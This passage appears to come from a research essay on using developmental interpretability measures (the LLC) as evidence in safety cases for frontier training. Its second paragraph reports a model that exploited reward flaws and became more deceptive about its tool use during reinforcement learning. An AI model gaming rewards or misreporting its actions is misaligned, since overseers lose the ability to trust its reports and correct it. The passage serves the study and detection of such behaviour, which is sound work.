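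Safety cases may offer the program a better opportunity. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier reinforcement learning runs continue. Evidence that no new disposition has formed since the last checkpoint would be valuable in a safety case, and developmental interpretability aims to supply that kind of evidence. But a measurement needs a known rate of missed changes to be useful there, and nobody has established one for the LLC in any large model. In Pythia-1B, the LLC estimate barely responded to the growth of circuit components that had already formed.

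*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment (2025)* describes a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to exploit flaws in its rewards during reinforcement learning. It became more deceptive about its tool use as training went on, while a baseline model became less so. OpenAI already has the checkpoints, so its researchers could estimate refined LLCs for both models, without knowing which is which, and see whether the estimates identify the deceptive one before its behavior does.
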